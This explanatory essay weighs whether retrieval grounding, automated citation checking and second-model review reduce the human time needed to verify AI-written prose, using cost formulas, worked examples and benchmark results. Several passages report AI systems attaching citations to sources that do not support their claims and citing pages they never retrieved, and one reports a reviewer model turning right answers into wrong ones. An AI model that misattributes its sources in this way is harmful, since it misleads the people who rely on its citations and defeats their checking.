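# Whether automated checking can cut the human cost of verifying AI output

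## The argument from verification cost, and the tools meant to lower it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text in seconds. Lawyers, analysts, researchers and teachers use them to draft memos, reports and course material, but some of the output is false. Verification cost is the human time, skill and money needed to establish that an AI output is fit to rely on. Several writers, many of them lawyers, make the verification-cost argument, which holds that this cost cancels much or all of the time the AI saved. Developers have meanwhile built tools that do some of the checking automatically. Programmers have long relied on such tools, but it is much less clear how much human work they remove when the output is ordinary prose.

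Suppose a litigator asks an AI system for a research memo and gets back twelve well-written pages with forty citations. Before she puts any of it in a brief, she has to check that each case is real and that its name, court and year match (citation existence). She also has to read enough of each opinion to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it (citation support), because a real, correctly cited case can hold the opposite of the point it is cited for. She must also compare any quotations with the originals and check whether later decisions have overruled any of the cases.

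None of this would show her what the memo left out, so her side could still lose the motion even if all forty citations passed. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) separates errors of commission, which are in the text and which a lawyer can check against the record, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the AI missed. Nothing in the text points to an omission, and Williams argues that a lawyer can find one only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do.

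In *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, an Above the Law column, Stephen Embry and Melissa Rogozinski imagine an AI doing research that would normally take ten hours and returning 25 citations. They estimate that confirming that every case exists and stands for what the AI attributes to it could take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes a citation, and at that rate the litigator's forty citations would take her nearly thirteen hours. The eight-hour figure is a guess. The length of an answer is also a poor guide to how long it takes to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that a brief answer may contain one assumption that takes days to investigate, while an expert may get through a long synthesis of familiar material quickly.

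### The steps of the argument

Stripped down, the argument runs like this:

1. Errors in AI text look like correct text, so a reader cannot pick them out by skimming.
2. Whoever relies on the text, or presents it to others, must therefore check it.
3. Checking takes human time, and for serious work that time comes close to the time the AI saved.
4. So the net value of using the AI is often small.

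The usual explanation for why the errors look plausible is how language models work. A model generates text by predicting a likely next word or word fragment, and *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) stresses that it does so without any internal concept of legal truth. An invented case therefore has a likely name and a likely court. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, describes the consequence for science. Producing a plausible paper used to take expertise and a lot of labor, so plausibility was some evidence that a serious person had done serious work. Reviewers relied on that rough filter, perhaps without noticing, and it is weaker now that AI can generate plausible papers easily.

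Professional rules oblige lawyers to check AI output, and people in other fields take on the obligation when they put their name to something. The discharge cost is the cost of doing enough checking to satisfy this duty to verify, which may differ from the cost of finding out whether the output is sound. A lawyer's signature on a filing certifies that a review took place but, as Williams observes, not that the review was any good. Lawyers do have a strong motive to check, since sanctions, malpractice claims and lost reputation cost them more than checking does, according to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026).

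The argument depends mostly on the claim about time, an empirical claim that people made before they had measurements. *Caveat Lector* (2024) already argued that having to verify every response largely defeats the purpose of using a language model to save resources. Ma describes in more detail what takes time in checking a scientific paper. The reader has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, test whether the evidence supports the claim, judge the methods, and keep track of limitations and contradictions. Some of these steps are quick, but tracing whether a conclusion holds is slow, and every new reader who wants to be sure has to repeat it.

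The same complaint appears outside law and science. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) uses "verification bottleneck" for the point at which checking AI text, rather than typing, limits how much an organization can produce. It describes the problem as acute in healthcare.

### Yuvaraj's paradox

The best-known version belongs to Joshua Yuvaraj, a senior lecturer at the University of Auckland. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that gains in efficiency from AI in legal practice meet "a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" the output, so that the net value to lawyers is often negligible. Austin (2026), in *Verification-Value Paradox*, a note on an e-discovery blog, gives the equation in one line:

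net value of AI = efficiency gain − verification cost

The efficiency gain covers savings in time, salaries and firm resources. The verification cost covers manually checking outputs for accuracy, completeness and relevance. In Embry and Rogozinski's figures, ten hours saved minus eight hours of checking leaves a net gain of two hours. When the two amounts are that close, a modest change in either has a large effect on the net value. For example, a tool that cut checking by two hours would double it.

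The equation is hard to dispute as accounting. The paradox is the further claim that the verification cost rises along with the efficiency gain. Yuvaraj derives it from two flaws in the technology. Models have no built-in link to the facts, which he treats as a flaw of reality, and users cannot see how a model reached its answer, which is a flaw of transparency. A lawyer who could inspect the reasoning might be able to trust the result, but since she cannot, she has to check the result itself. *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, a newspaper commentary by Yuvaraj, adds another reason: the more lawyers trust AI, the more harm its mistakes do to clients, and the more important it is to verify.

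That last step doesn't follow, because a stronger reason to check doesn't necessarily mean more work checking. The work grows if lawyers check more thoroughly or have more to check, as when a firm produces three memos in the time it used to need for one. It can also shrink if each check takes less effort. Yuvaraj himself presents the paradox in the commentary as a hypothesis, and Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply, objects that no time-and-motion data support it.

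According to Above the Law, his paper concludes that automated checking does not relieve the cost of verification, because the flaws of reality and transparency may affect the checking systems too. That reason is only a possibility, and a checker can be fallible and opaque and still catch most of the errors that a lawyer would otherwise have to find by hand. Researchers can measure how many errors it catches and whether the lawyer can then safely stop looking.

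### The economic version

Yuvaraj's equation describes one lawyer and one task. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of a whole economy around the same imbalance. They give every task two costs. The cost to automate it is

cost to automate = H ÷ [K × (A + P)]

where H stands for how much information the task demands, K for computing power, A for public knowledge and P for proprietary knowledge. Computing power and knowledge both grow, so this cost keeps falling. The cost for a human to verify the result is

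cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

where t is the time before the truth of an outcome reveals itself, S is the checker's accumulated experience and w is the checker's wage. For a compiler error t is a matter of milliseconds. For a venture capital investment it is years, and during those years whoever approved the investment is on the hook for it. Computing power does not appear in this formula at all.

Experienced people check output faster, but they are also paid more. If their wages rise faster than their experience, the best expert costs more per check than a mediocre one.

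In this model, an organization can safely hand a task to AI only if automating it costs less than the human wage and verifying the output costs less than B, the most the organization is willing to pay for checking. Many tasks will be cheap enough to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues call this region the "Runaway Risk Zone" and expect it to widen as computing gets cheaper, because firms profit from deploying AI there whether or not anyone can afford to check its work. This forecast is gloomier than Yuvaraj's, in which a careful lawyer gains little from AI, because here a careless firm gains a good deal while creating a hidden risk.

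Once a check becomes measurable, as when software passes a unit test, the model classifies it as execution, the part of work that machines do cheaply. Verification then includes only the checks that nobody has yet mechanized. The statement that human time bounds verification is therefore partly true by definition, and it does not settle how much of the litigator's afternoon could be automated.

The paper also considers using AI to verify AI. The cost of checking then becomes the lower of the human cost above and a machine cost that falls as computing power grows. More tasks fit within the budget, and the economy looks better verified. But if the writing model and the checking model share weaknesses, they will tend to make mistakes on the same items, and these correlated errors will pass through the check unnoticed. Catalini and colleagues represent the damage with a multiplier on the rate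 at which AI systems drift from what people intended, and they suppose it can be much larger than one. Murray's MIT Sloan summary of the work, *Seeing real value from AI*, relays their description of the practice as a "tempting shortcut" and Catalini's warning of a false sense of confidence. The mechanism is sound, but the size of the multiplier is an assumption, and measuring it would require testing actual pairs of models.

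### Who pays when the user does not check

If the litigator files the brief without checking it, her own net value by Yuvaraj's equation becomes the full ten hours. Opposing counsel and somebody at the court must then each look up the forty citations, and neither benefits from the other's work. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) adds that if authorities are missing, the court has to hold hearings and decide on sanctions.

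*AI Debt* (2026) calls this transfer "AI debt", by analogy with technical debt, which comes from programming shortcuts that someone will have to repair later. AI debt is the accumulated obligation to fix AI-generated work that people produced faster than they validated it. Like a loan, it has a principal and an interest rate, but the work of fixing it often falls to judges, reviewers, managers, teachers and colleagues rather than the person who created it. Any study that times only the immediate user will therefore overstate the savings. Celik and Al-Hashimi use a narrower notion, "verification debt", which begins only when someone bases a further claim or decision on an unchecked one, so a wild idea that everybody recognizes as such creates no debt.

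Sometimes the work of checking moves within an institution. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written study materials in a university course, favors having a named tutor check the material before release over leaving it to the students. One tutor's check serves everyone, so in a large course it takes little time per student. But unless the workload allocation includes the tutor's hours, the efficiency gain depends on unpaid work by graduate teachers on insecure contracts.

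People without a lawyer are worse placed to check AI output. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 Reddit accounts by people who had used AI for legal problems, along with 5,341 community reactions. A minority compared answers across models or asked other users before acting. Far more did not mention verification. That omission is weak evidence that they didn't check, but it is reasonable to worry that checking falls to the people least able to do it.

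### Why code and formal proof are different

A programmer who receives AI-written code can run a test suite, a set of small programs that feed the code chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. This takes seconds, and nobody has to read the code. An AI agent can run the same tests, see what failed and try again before a human looks at the code. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean takes a proof written in a formal language and checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by the rules of logic. It rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

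*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) assigns each task a verifiability between 0 and 1, according to how far a machine can check the output. For a standard report, which has low verifiability, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the job because somebody has to read it. For a new algorithm with a good test suite, effort also grows in proportion, but at a lower rate, because the agent corrects some of its own mistakes. Even perfect tests would leave some human effort, since people still have to decide what they want and a test can reject a wrong answer without supplying the right one.

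Most prose has nothing like a test suite. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes applying to law a design from AI mathematics, "LLM proposes, verifier disposes", in which nothing reaches the user unless it passes a strict mechanical check. It acknowledges that a mathematical statement can usually be proved or disproved, whereas legal questions often have several genuine interpretations that compete. Ma argues that the form of prose is another obstacle. An author starts with something like a network of claims, evidence and assumptions, and flattens it into readable paragraphs. The reviewer has to rebuild the network before testing any link in it, and AI text may never have had one. Ma proposes that research papers come with a graph like those used in Lean projects, where mathematicians break a long theorem into small claims that different people can check separately. The graph would make papers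 easier to inspect but would not certify anything.

The contrast has limits, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, across 372 families of problems and at various stages of verification, as an example of output arriving faster than mathematicians can digest it. Review also lags behind output in software. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of AI use at hackathons, found that programmers who preferred to review code in small pieces stopped doing so under time pressure. It also cites earlier work in which the burden of review offset the gains in speed in everyday software development.

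Some aspects of prose can also be checked mechanically. A database can show whether a cited case exists. Judging whether the case supports a sentence takes interpretation, but only of one passage and one claim. Tools for checking prose try to make use of such limited checks.

### Three tools

In retrieval grounding, the model fetches documents first and writes its answer from them, usually with citations. This is meant to save the reader from searching for sources. Ordinary AI output gives little indication of where a statement came from, which *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) names as one reason attorneys have trouble verifying it. With a grounded answer, the litigator should be able to click through to the opinion and read the relevant passage. Grounding is also meant to reduce errors by giving the model the right documents.

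Automated citation checking works on text that already exists. To check whether cited sources exist, a program looks up each reference in a database and compares the details. To check support, it obtains the source and has a model judge whether the passage backs the claim. Automating the first check would spare the litigator forty clerical lookups. A tool that did the second well would save her far more time, because reading the opinions is the slow part.

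In second-model review, another model, or another run of the same one, looks for errors in an output. This is meant to spare the human the first critical reading, and in principle it can look for contradictions, bad arithmetic and gaps in the argument as well as check citations. A model asked to check can find problems that it overlooks when asked to produce an answer. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), models received tax problems with a contradiction planted in the facts. When asked to solve the problems, they ignored the contradiction and gave confident answers, but they reported it when asked to check the same input.

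Running these tools also costs money, sometimes many times more than generating the text they check. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which had AI agents fact-check AI-written misinformation, put the cost of generating an article with the cheapest models at about 0.1 cents and the cost of checking it at over 20 cents, a ratio above 100. That is still far less than the cost of an hour of a lawyer's time, so whether a check is worth running will usually depend on how much human work remains afterwards.

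That remainder has several parts. The review burden is the share of an output that a person must still inspect to keep errors within a set tolerance. Residual error is the share of errors left after all human and automated checks. A false alarm is a correct claim that a checker flags as wrong, so that somebody has to investigate a problem that does not exist. Over-reliance is accepting a machine's answer or verdict when it is wrong, as the litigator would do if she saw a green tick beside a misread case and did not open the opinion.

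## When an automated check saves human time: a cost model

Checking a text involves several kinds of work, and a tool that removes one kind may still leave the reader with the slowest. Ma divides what a reader does to verify a scientific paper into six parts, and each of the three tools can take over some of them.

| Part of verification | What a tool can do | What stays with the person |
|---|---|---|
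| Finding the claims | A second model can split the text into separate claims | Deciding which claims matter |
| Locating the evidence | Retrieval grounding supplies passages, and citation checking looks up sources | Finding evidence that the tools did not fetch |
| Recovering assumptions | A second model can suggest unstated ones | Deciding whether they hold |
| Checking support | Citation checking compares each claim with its source | Settling flags and disputed readings |
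| Judging methods | A second model can raise objections | Deciding whether the method suits the question |
| Noting limits | A second model can look for contradictions | Knowing what the text ought to have mentioned |

Automated checking is easier when comparing two pieces of text is enough to identify an error. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write up medical consultations, used a panel of models from two families to examine suspected errors in the notes. The panel confirmed 32% of the suspected dose errors but only 6% of the suspected omissions. A checker can compare a dose with the transcript, but identifying an omission requires judging what the note should have contained. A panel that looks for specific text as evidence will tend to reject suspected omissions, so the low figure doesn't show that omissions were rare.

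The steps a person still has to do limit how much time an automated check can save. If locating evidence takes a third of a reviewer's time, a tool that does it instantly and perfectly saves only a third of that time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule about how much faster a computer program can run when only part of it speeds up. Based on figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, the time experts spend reviewing each output would limit the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6-fold, even if the model wrote every answer instantly and correctly.

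### A worked example

For a checker that flags suspicious claims for a person to read, the human cost is

human cost = (flags × minutes per flag) + (spot checks × minutes per spot check) + set-up time

A checker's sensitivity is the share of errors it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims it flags. These rates determine how many claims it flags and how many errors it misses. The example below expresses residual error as a share of all claims in the document.

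If a report has 100 claims, five of them wrong, a checker with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate will flag, on average, 4.5 of the errors and 9.5 of the 95 correct claims, or 14 claims in total. That leaves an average of half an error among the 86 unflagged claims. If comparing a claim with its source takes ten minutes, checking all 100 would take nearly 17 hours, while checking only the 14 flagged claims would take two hours and twenty minutes.

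If the person corrects every flagged error, the residual error is 0.5%, which meets a tolerance of 1% but not one of 0.1%. To reach 0.1% with the same checker, the person would have to find most of the remaining errors, which look no different from the correct claims. That would mean reading about 69 of the 86 unflagged claims, so the review burden would rise from 14% to 83%. Alternatively, a checker that catches 98% of errors would reach 0.1%.

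Even the 1% result assumes that the reader recognizes every real error she is shown. If she recognizes only 80% of them, 1.4 errors remain and the report fails the looser tolerance too.

How strict the tolerance should be depends on what an error costs later. In Lijo's model of a worker checking a draft, there is an error rate below which checking costs more than it saves:

break-even error rate = time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing a found one)

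If it takes five minutes to find an error, ten to repair it and 600 to deal with one that was missed, checking saves time only when the error rate is above about 0.85%. If a missed error takes 5,000 minutes to deal with, that threshold falls to 0.1%. The model also implies that better drafts save time but don't reduce the errors that get through until the drafts are good enough that nobody needs to check them, because a worker who knows the error rate checks better drafts less. Faster checking does reduce the errors that get through. These results assume a particular curve for how quickly people find errors, and Lijo's experiment used AI reviewers.

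### What a flag costs

A flag that names a specific problem should take less time to settle than a claim the reader must examine from scratch. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye et al., 2026) found a similar gap in models checking mathematical proofs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the same model scored 0.68 when judging whole proofs and 0.90 when judging whether a particular proposed error was real and serious. People may not gain as much, but a flag that doesn't name the problem probably loses some of the saving.

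The time needed to review each flag also depends on the kind of error. A reader can fix a wrong figure by copying the right one from a table, but a claim that overstates the scope of a finding may have no single correction. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, and set a review budget that covered a fifth of them. When the queue put the likeliest errors first, 88% of the wrong answers remained uncorrected. A queue that also considered severity and ease of repair reduced this to 72%. It reached nearly all the wrong numbers but none of the errors of scope, so a reviewer who starts with the easy flags may leave subtler errors uncorrected.

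Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, applies this kind of arithmetic to US food aid. States that pay out the wrong amounts too often will soon have to bear part of the program's cost. The simulation compares reviewers who search the riskiest cases with reviewers who follow up flags from an AI system that has read the case file. It assumes that:

- the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file;
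- 80% of its flags are real errors;
- a flag takes five minutes to check, against ten for an ordinary search of one part of a case;
- a reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors flagged, against 50% in an ordinary search.

In California, following up flags alone brings the error rate below the penalty threshold at little cost. In Massachusetts, it doesn't, because some errors leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Following up flags and then searching unflagged cases brings 26 of 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, compared with 19 for flags alone. Searching by risk alone brings 25 below it, but at the median costs about seven times as much as the combination. These savings depend partly on the assumed minutes and success rates, and the simulation excludes the cost of building the system. More generally, a checker's sensitivity applies only to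 errors that leave some trace in the material it checks.

False alarms damage the text if nobody checks them. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) describes a model that reviewed another model's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, correcting 98 wrong answers but changing 122 right ones to wrong. A second reviewer, which had scored the same as the first when answering the questions itself, corrected 93 wrong answers and changed 66 right ones to wrong. In the worked example, a program that deleted every flagged claim would remove 9.5 correct claims along with 4.5 errors.

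When most of the output is wrong, as with AI attempts at hard mathematical problems, it makes more sense for the expert to read what the checker passes. The cost is then the number of reviews per valid result:

reviews per valid result = 1 + (invalid results passed ÷ valid results passed)

If one proof in ten is valid and the checker rejects 80% of the invalid ones and 5% of the valid ones, the expert reads about 2.9 proofs for each valid one, instead of ten. A stricter threshold would reduce the reading but discard more valid proofs. Nie and colleagues found that polling the same model more times soon stopped improving this trade-off. Having a model propose specific errors and then test each one did improve it, cutting the number of invalid proofs experts had to read by 46% on average.

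### Set-up and spot checks

This calculation requires the checker's two rates, and overall accuracy is a poor substitute for them. The checker in the worked example judges 90 of the 100 claims correctly, while a useless checker that passed every claim would judge 95 correctly.

Measuring the rates takes human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to estimate how often a model's answers are correct. People can check a random sample, or they can measure a second model's error rates and let it judge the rest. On a set of multiple-choice questions, using the second model saved human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings, even under idealized conditions. The study estimated an average rather than finding individual errors, but setting up a checker to find them requires the same kind of labeling. That labeling is easier to justify if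 the measurements remain valid for many documents.

Getting test cases takes less work if known errors are planted. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests this for testing reviewers, and recommends counting false alarms as well as misses, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise look perfect. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, warns that a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and poor at catching those the writing model makes. A checker's sensitivity to planted errors may therefore overstate its sensitivity to real ones.

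Spot checks of unflagged claims can test whether the residual error is as low as the firm believes, but they take a lot of human time when errors are rare. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule: to be 95% confident that the error rate is below some level, a person must check about three divided by that level claims in a row without finding an error. That is roughly 300 claims for a 1% error rate and 3,000 for 0.1%. The example report has only a thirtieth of those 3,000 claims, so the checks have to cover many documents.

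### Adding a second checker

Suppose the firm adds a second checker with the same rates, and a person reads every claim that either one flags. If their mistakes are independent, both miss an error 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. Missed errors fall from 0.5 to 0.05, which meets the 0.1% tolerance. Flagged claims rise from 14 to 23, because about 18 correct claims are now flagged. Reading them takes just under four hours, compared with nearly 14 hours to reach the same tolerance with one checker.

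But this result depends on independence. If each checker misses a share m of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this relation to an AI system and its AI auditor. A correlation of 0 means the misses are independent. At 1, the checkers miss the same errors, so the second catches nothing the first missed.

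| Correlation between misses | Share of errors both miss | Errors left per 100 claims | Meets the 0.1% tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.095 | Barely |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 0.23 | No |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.50 | No |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among the errors of nine model judges, so that value is realistic. At that level, the second checker still catches more than half of the errors the first one misses, but the report does not meet the tolerance that two independent checkers would have met easily.

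Checkers miss the same errors partly because they share training data, tools or a parent model, and partly because some cases are hard for everybody. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which 27 programs written independently from the same specification failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Buying the second checker from another company should therefore help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Even a human reviewer isn't fully independent if she relies on the same faulty reference work as the model.

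The problem gets worse as checks accumulate, because the errors that survive the early checks tend to be the ones that fool checkers. Han works through a case in which half of the answers start out wrong, each check catches 70% of errors and the correlation is 0.3. After two checks, assuming independence understates the remaining failures by a factor of 1.6. After five, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected under independence.

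Adding checkers of the same kind cannot remove any errors that they all miss. In the worked example, if they all miss the same 4% of errors, 0.2 errors per 100 claims would remain no matter how many checkers are added. Each added checker also raises more false alarms, and five independent checkers would together flag about 39 of the 95 correct claims. Han advises changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding similar checkers.

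### Deferring the uncertain cases

Selective prediction means the machine decides the cases it is confident about and defers the rest to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer. The share of cases the machine decides is its coverage, and the remainder is the review burden. Raising the required confidence should lower the error rate among the cases the machine decides, but it also sends more cases to the person.

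*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives an example. The model was wrong on 7.3% of 1,218 test questions, but on only 2.6% of the four-fifths it was most confident about. A person who read only the remaining fifth would encounter 64 of the 89 errors. The 427 most confident answers contained no errors. By the rule for clean checks, that supports an error rate below about 0.7%, which is enough for a tolerance of 1% but not 0.1%.

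The procedure can also try to resolve uncertain cases before a person reads them. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, a model judges whether an answer is correct. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web and judges again. If its confidence is still too low, it leaves the case for a person. The researchers set both confidence thresholds on questions with known answers to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen level.

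The error rates stayed within the targets, but under a strict target the judges left most cases undecided. With 5% error allowed, they decided at most 21% of cases, and often almost none. With 20% allowed, they decided between 14% and all of them, depending on the judge and the questions. The judges were small open models, and stronger ones should decide more. The thresholds also depend on new cases resembling the ones used to set them.

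If a tool doesn't report its confidence, the reader has no basis for skipping anything and must read the whole output. *The Checking Problem* (2026) adds that choosing the confidence threshold in hindsight makes the review burden look much smaller in evaluations than it will be in use.

### What a clean spot check is worth

People without a checker often sample. The litigator might look up five of her forty citations, find nothing wrong and file the brief. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much such a pass should reassure her. In their model a document is either reliable, with no false claims, or unreliable, with f false claims among n. A reviewer checks b claims at random and passes the document if none is false. A reliable document always passes, and an unreliable one passes with probability

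q = C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. The predictive value of a pass is the probability that a document is reliable given that it passed. By Bayes' rule,

predictive value of pass = p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × q]

where p is the probability that the document was reliable before anyone checked it. If the litigator thinks it equally likely that her memo is clean or has two bad citations, q is 0.76. Five clean lookups raise her probability that the memo is reliable from 50% to only 57%.

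A pass is weaker evidence for a longer document, because the checks are more likely to miss the false claims among more true ones. With two false claims and five checks, the predictive value of a pass is 82% for a document of ten claims and 53% for one of 80. The longer document also passes more often, which may look like better quality. If the number of errors grows in proportion to length, the predictive value falls much less, so the problem is worst for long documents with few errors.

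The same formula gives the minimum number of claims to check. If a document is equally likely to contain two false claims or none, a predictive value of 80% requires checking 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. A predictive value of 90% requires checking 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80. For a given predictive value, the minimum grows roughly in proportion to the length of the AI output.

Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the pattern on documents assembled from claims with known labels. This tests the model's arithmetic more than whether its assumptions of random sampling and perfect checks are realistic. Imperfect checks increase the number required. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a reviewer tests a schedule against randomly chosen requirements from a list of 100 and gets each check right 90% of the time. She needs more than 300 passed checks to reduce the chance of overlooking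 a violation to 5%.

An automated checker can improve on these budgets because it examines every claim. Suppose it catches each false claim with 90% probability, and a person correctly judges every claim it flags. If the checker's misses are independent, two false claims both escape 1% of the time. A document that started with even odds of being reliable is then 99% likely to be reliable if the person confirms no errors, whatever its length. For 80 claims, the person reads eight to ten flagged claims, whereas random sampling requires reading 40 to reach 80%. If the checker always catches both errors or misses both, the chance that both escape rises to 10%, and the probability that the document is reliable falls to 91%.

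## Tests of retrieval grounding

Retrieval grounding saves the reader from searching for evidence only if the cited sources support the text. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang of Stanford University had people judge answers from four search engines that write prose with citations, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied.

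Citation recall measures what share of the claims that need citations are fully supported by the ones they have. Citation precision measures what share of the citations support their claims. A report that cited three sentences correctly and left fifty others that needed citations uncited would have perfect precision but very low recall. Later tests seem to disagree partly because some measure recall and others precision.

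### From question to cited answer

Suppose the litigator asks a grounded tool whether an employer can enforce a non-compete clause against someone it fired without cause. The tool first turns her question into search queries. If a query leaves out the state, the results may be valid law from the wrong state. The search can return only what is in its index, so it may miss an opinion that is behind a paywall or was issued last week.

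The system then ranks the results. It typically represents the query and each passage as a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes what the text is about, and scores each passage by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

where q is the query's vector and d is the passage's. A score near 1 means that the vectors point in almost the same direction. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) traces much of the mismatch between claims and citations to this step, because similarity is not logical support. An opinion that enforces a non-compete clause and one that refuses to may use nearly the same words and score about equally. The formula also gives the same result if q and d change places, whereas support runs in one direction. A paper showing that a catalyst enables a reaction supports the claim that it does, but the claim does not establish the paper's methods.

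Next, the system puts the best passages into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. A passage can seem to mean something else once the system takes it out of its document. For example, a paragraph in a court opinion that sets out the losing side's argument may look like the court's own view.

The model then writes the answer and can draw on its training as well as the passages. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited 13% of the pages its searches returned, Claude 20% and Grok 2%. Most uncited pages are probably irrelevant, but some may contradict the answer, and the reader can't easily tell whether any do.

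Finally, the system attaches citations, while it writes or afterwards. It may attach one to the wrong sentence or leave one out. In the same study, about 5% of the pages that ChatGPT cited were not among its search results. Some of these citations may be legitimate, for example if the user supplied the link.

Deep research agents repeat this cycle many times and combine the results into a long report. Several models often share the work, so a mistake in one model's notes can end up in the next model's draft.

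### Correct, supported and derived

A claim can be correct without support from the source it cites. *From Fluent to Verifiable* gives the example of ChemCrow, an AI chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. A chemist who checked the plan against those papers would have found the mismatch and had to look elsewhere for support.

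A claim can also be wrong even when its source fully supports it. If the litigator's tool accurately describes an opinion that a later court overruled, its sentence misstates the law even though the citation supports it.

It is harder to observe whether a model derived a claim from a source than whether the source supports the claim. A model might recall a legal rule from its training and then find a court opinion that agrees with it. This may not matter much to a reader who opens the opinion and reads it. But a source that the model picked to fit its answer is weaker evidence than one that shaped the answer, because the model may have passed over others that disagree. Comparing the claim with the source cannot show where the claim came from, so a researcher would have to change the source passage and see whether the answer changes too.

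Most current tests measure whether sources support a system's claims, usually by having a model compare each claim with the page it cites. A system can do badly on this measure and still write informative reports. *DREAM* (2026) scored an open-source agent from Smolagents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, at 58 out of 100 for factuality but below 5 for citation integrity, mainly because the agent rarely tied its claims to particular sources. A reader would have to find the evidence for nearly all of its claims.

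### What research agents score

For *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, with experts from 22 fields. To test citations, a judge model extracts each statement with the link it cites and removes repeats of the same fact. A program then fetches the page, and the judge model decides whether its text gives enough evidence for the statement. This gives two measures: precision, which is the share of citations that are supported, and the number of supported citations per report. Researchers still use both, for example in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026).

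In 2025, 90% of the citations from Perplexity's research agent were supported, compared with 81% for Google's and 78% for OpenAI's. Ordinary chatbots with a search tool ranged from 39% to 94%. Google's agent averaged 111 supported citations per report and Perplexity's averaged 31. These averages imply roughly 25 unsupported citations in a typical Google report and three or four in a Perplexity report. At ten minutes a citation, checking the Google report would take nearly 23 hours and the Perplexity report about six. Google's longer reports also scored higher for quality, so the higher-rated reports would take much longer to check.

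*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test and reported much lower figures. It ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. A program matched each sentence to its citations, checked whether each link opened and fetched the pages. A judge model then decided whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain.

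| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Part of the gap between these results and those of Du and colleagues comes from the scoring rules. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any that the citation was not meant to cover. It also scored each citation separately, so a sentence that needed two sources could fail on both. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing only 50 to 100 of its verdicts. The low figures therefore don't show that agents became worse after 2025, and some of the failures were probably milder than they sound.

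Almost every link opened and most pages were relevant, so a busy reader glancing at the citations would have found little wrong. Newer models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5.4. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but this pattern is a reason not to assume that their citations improved too.

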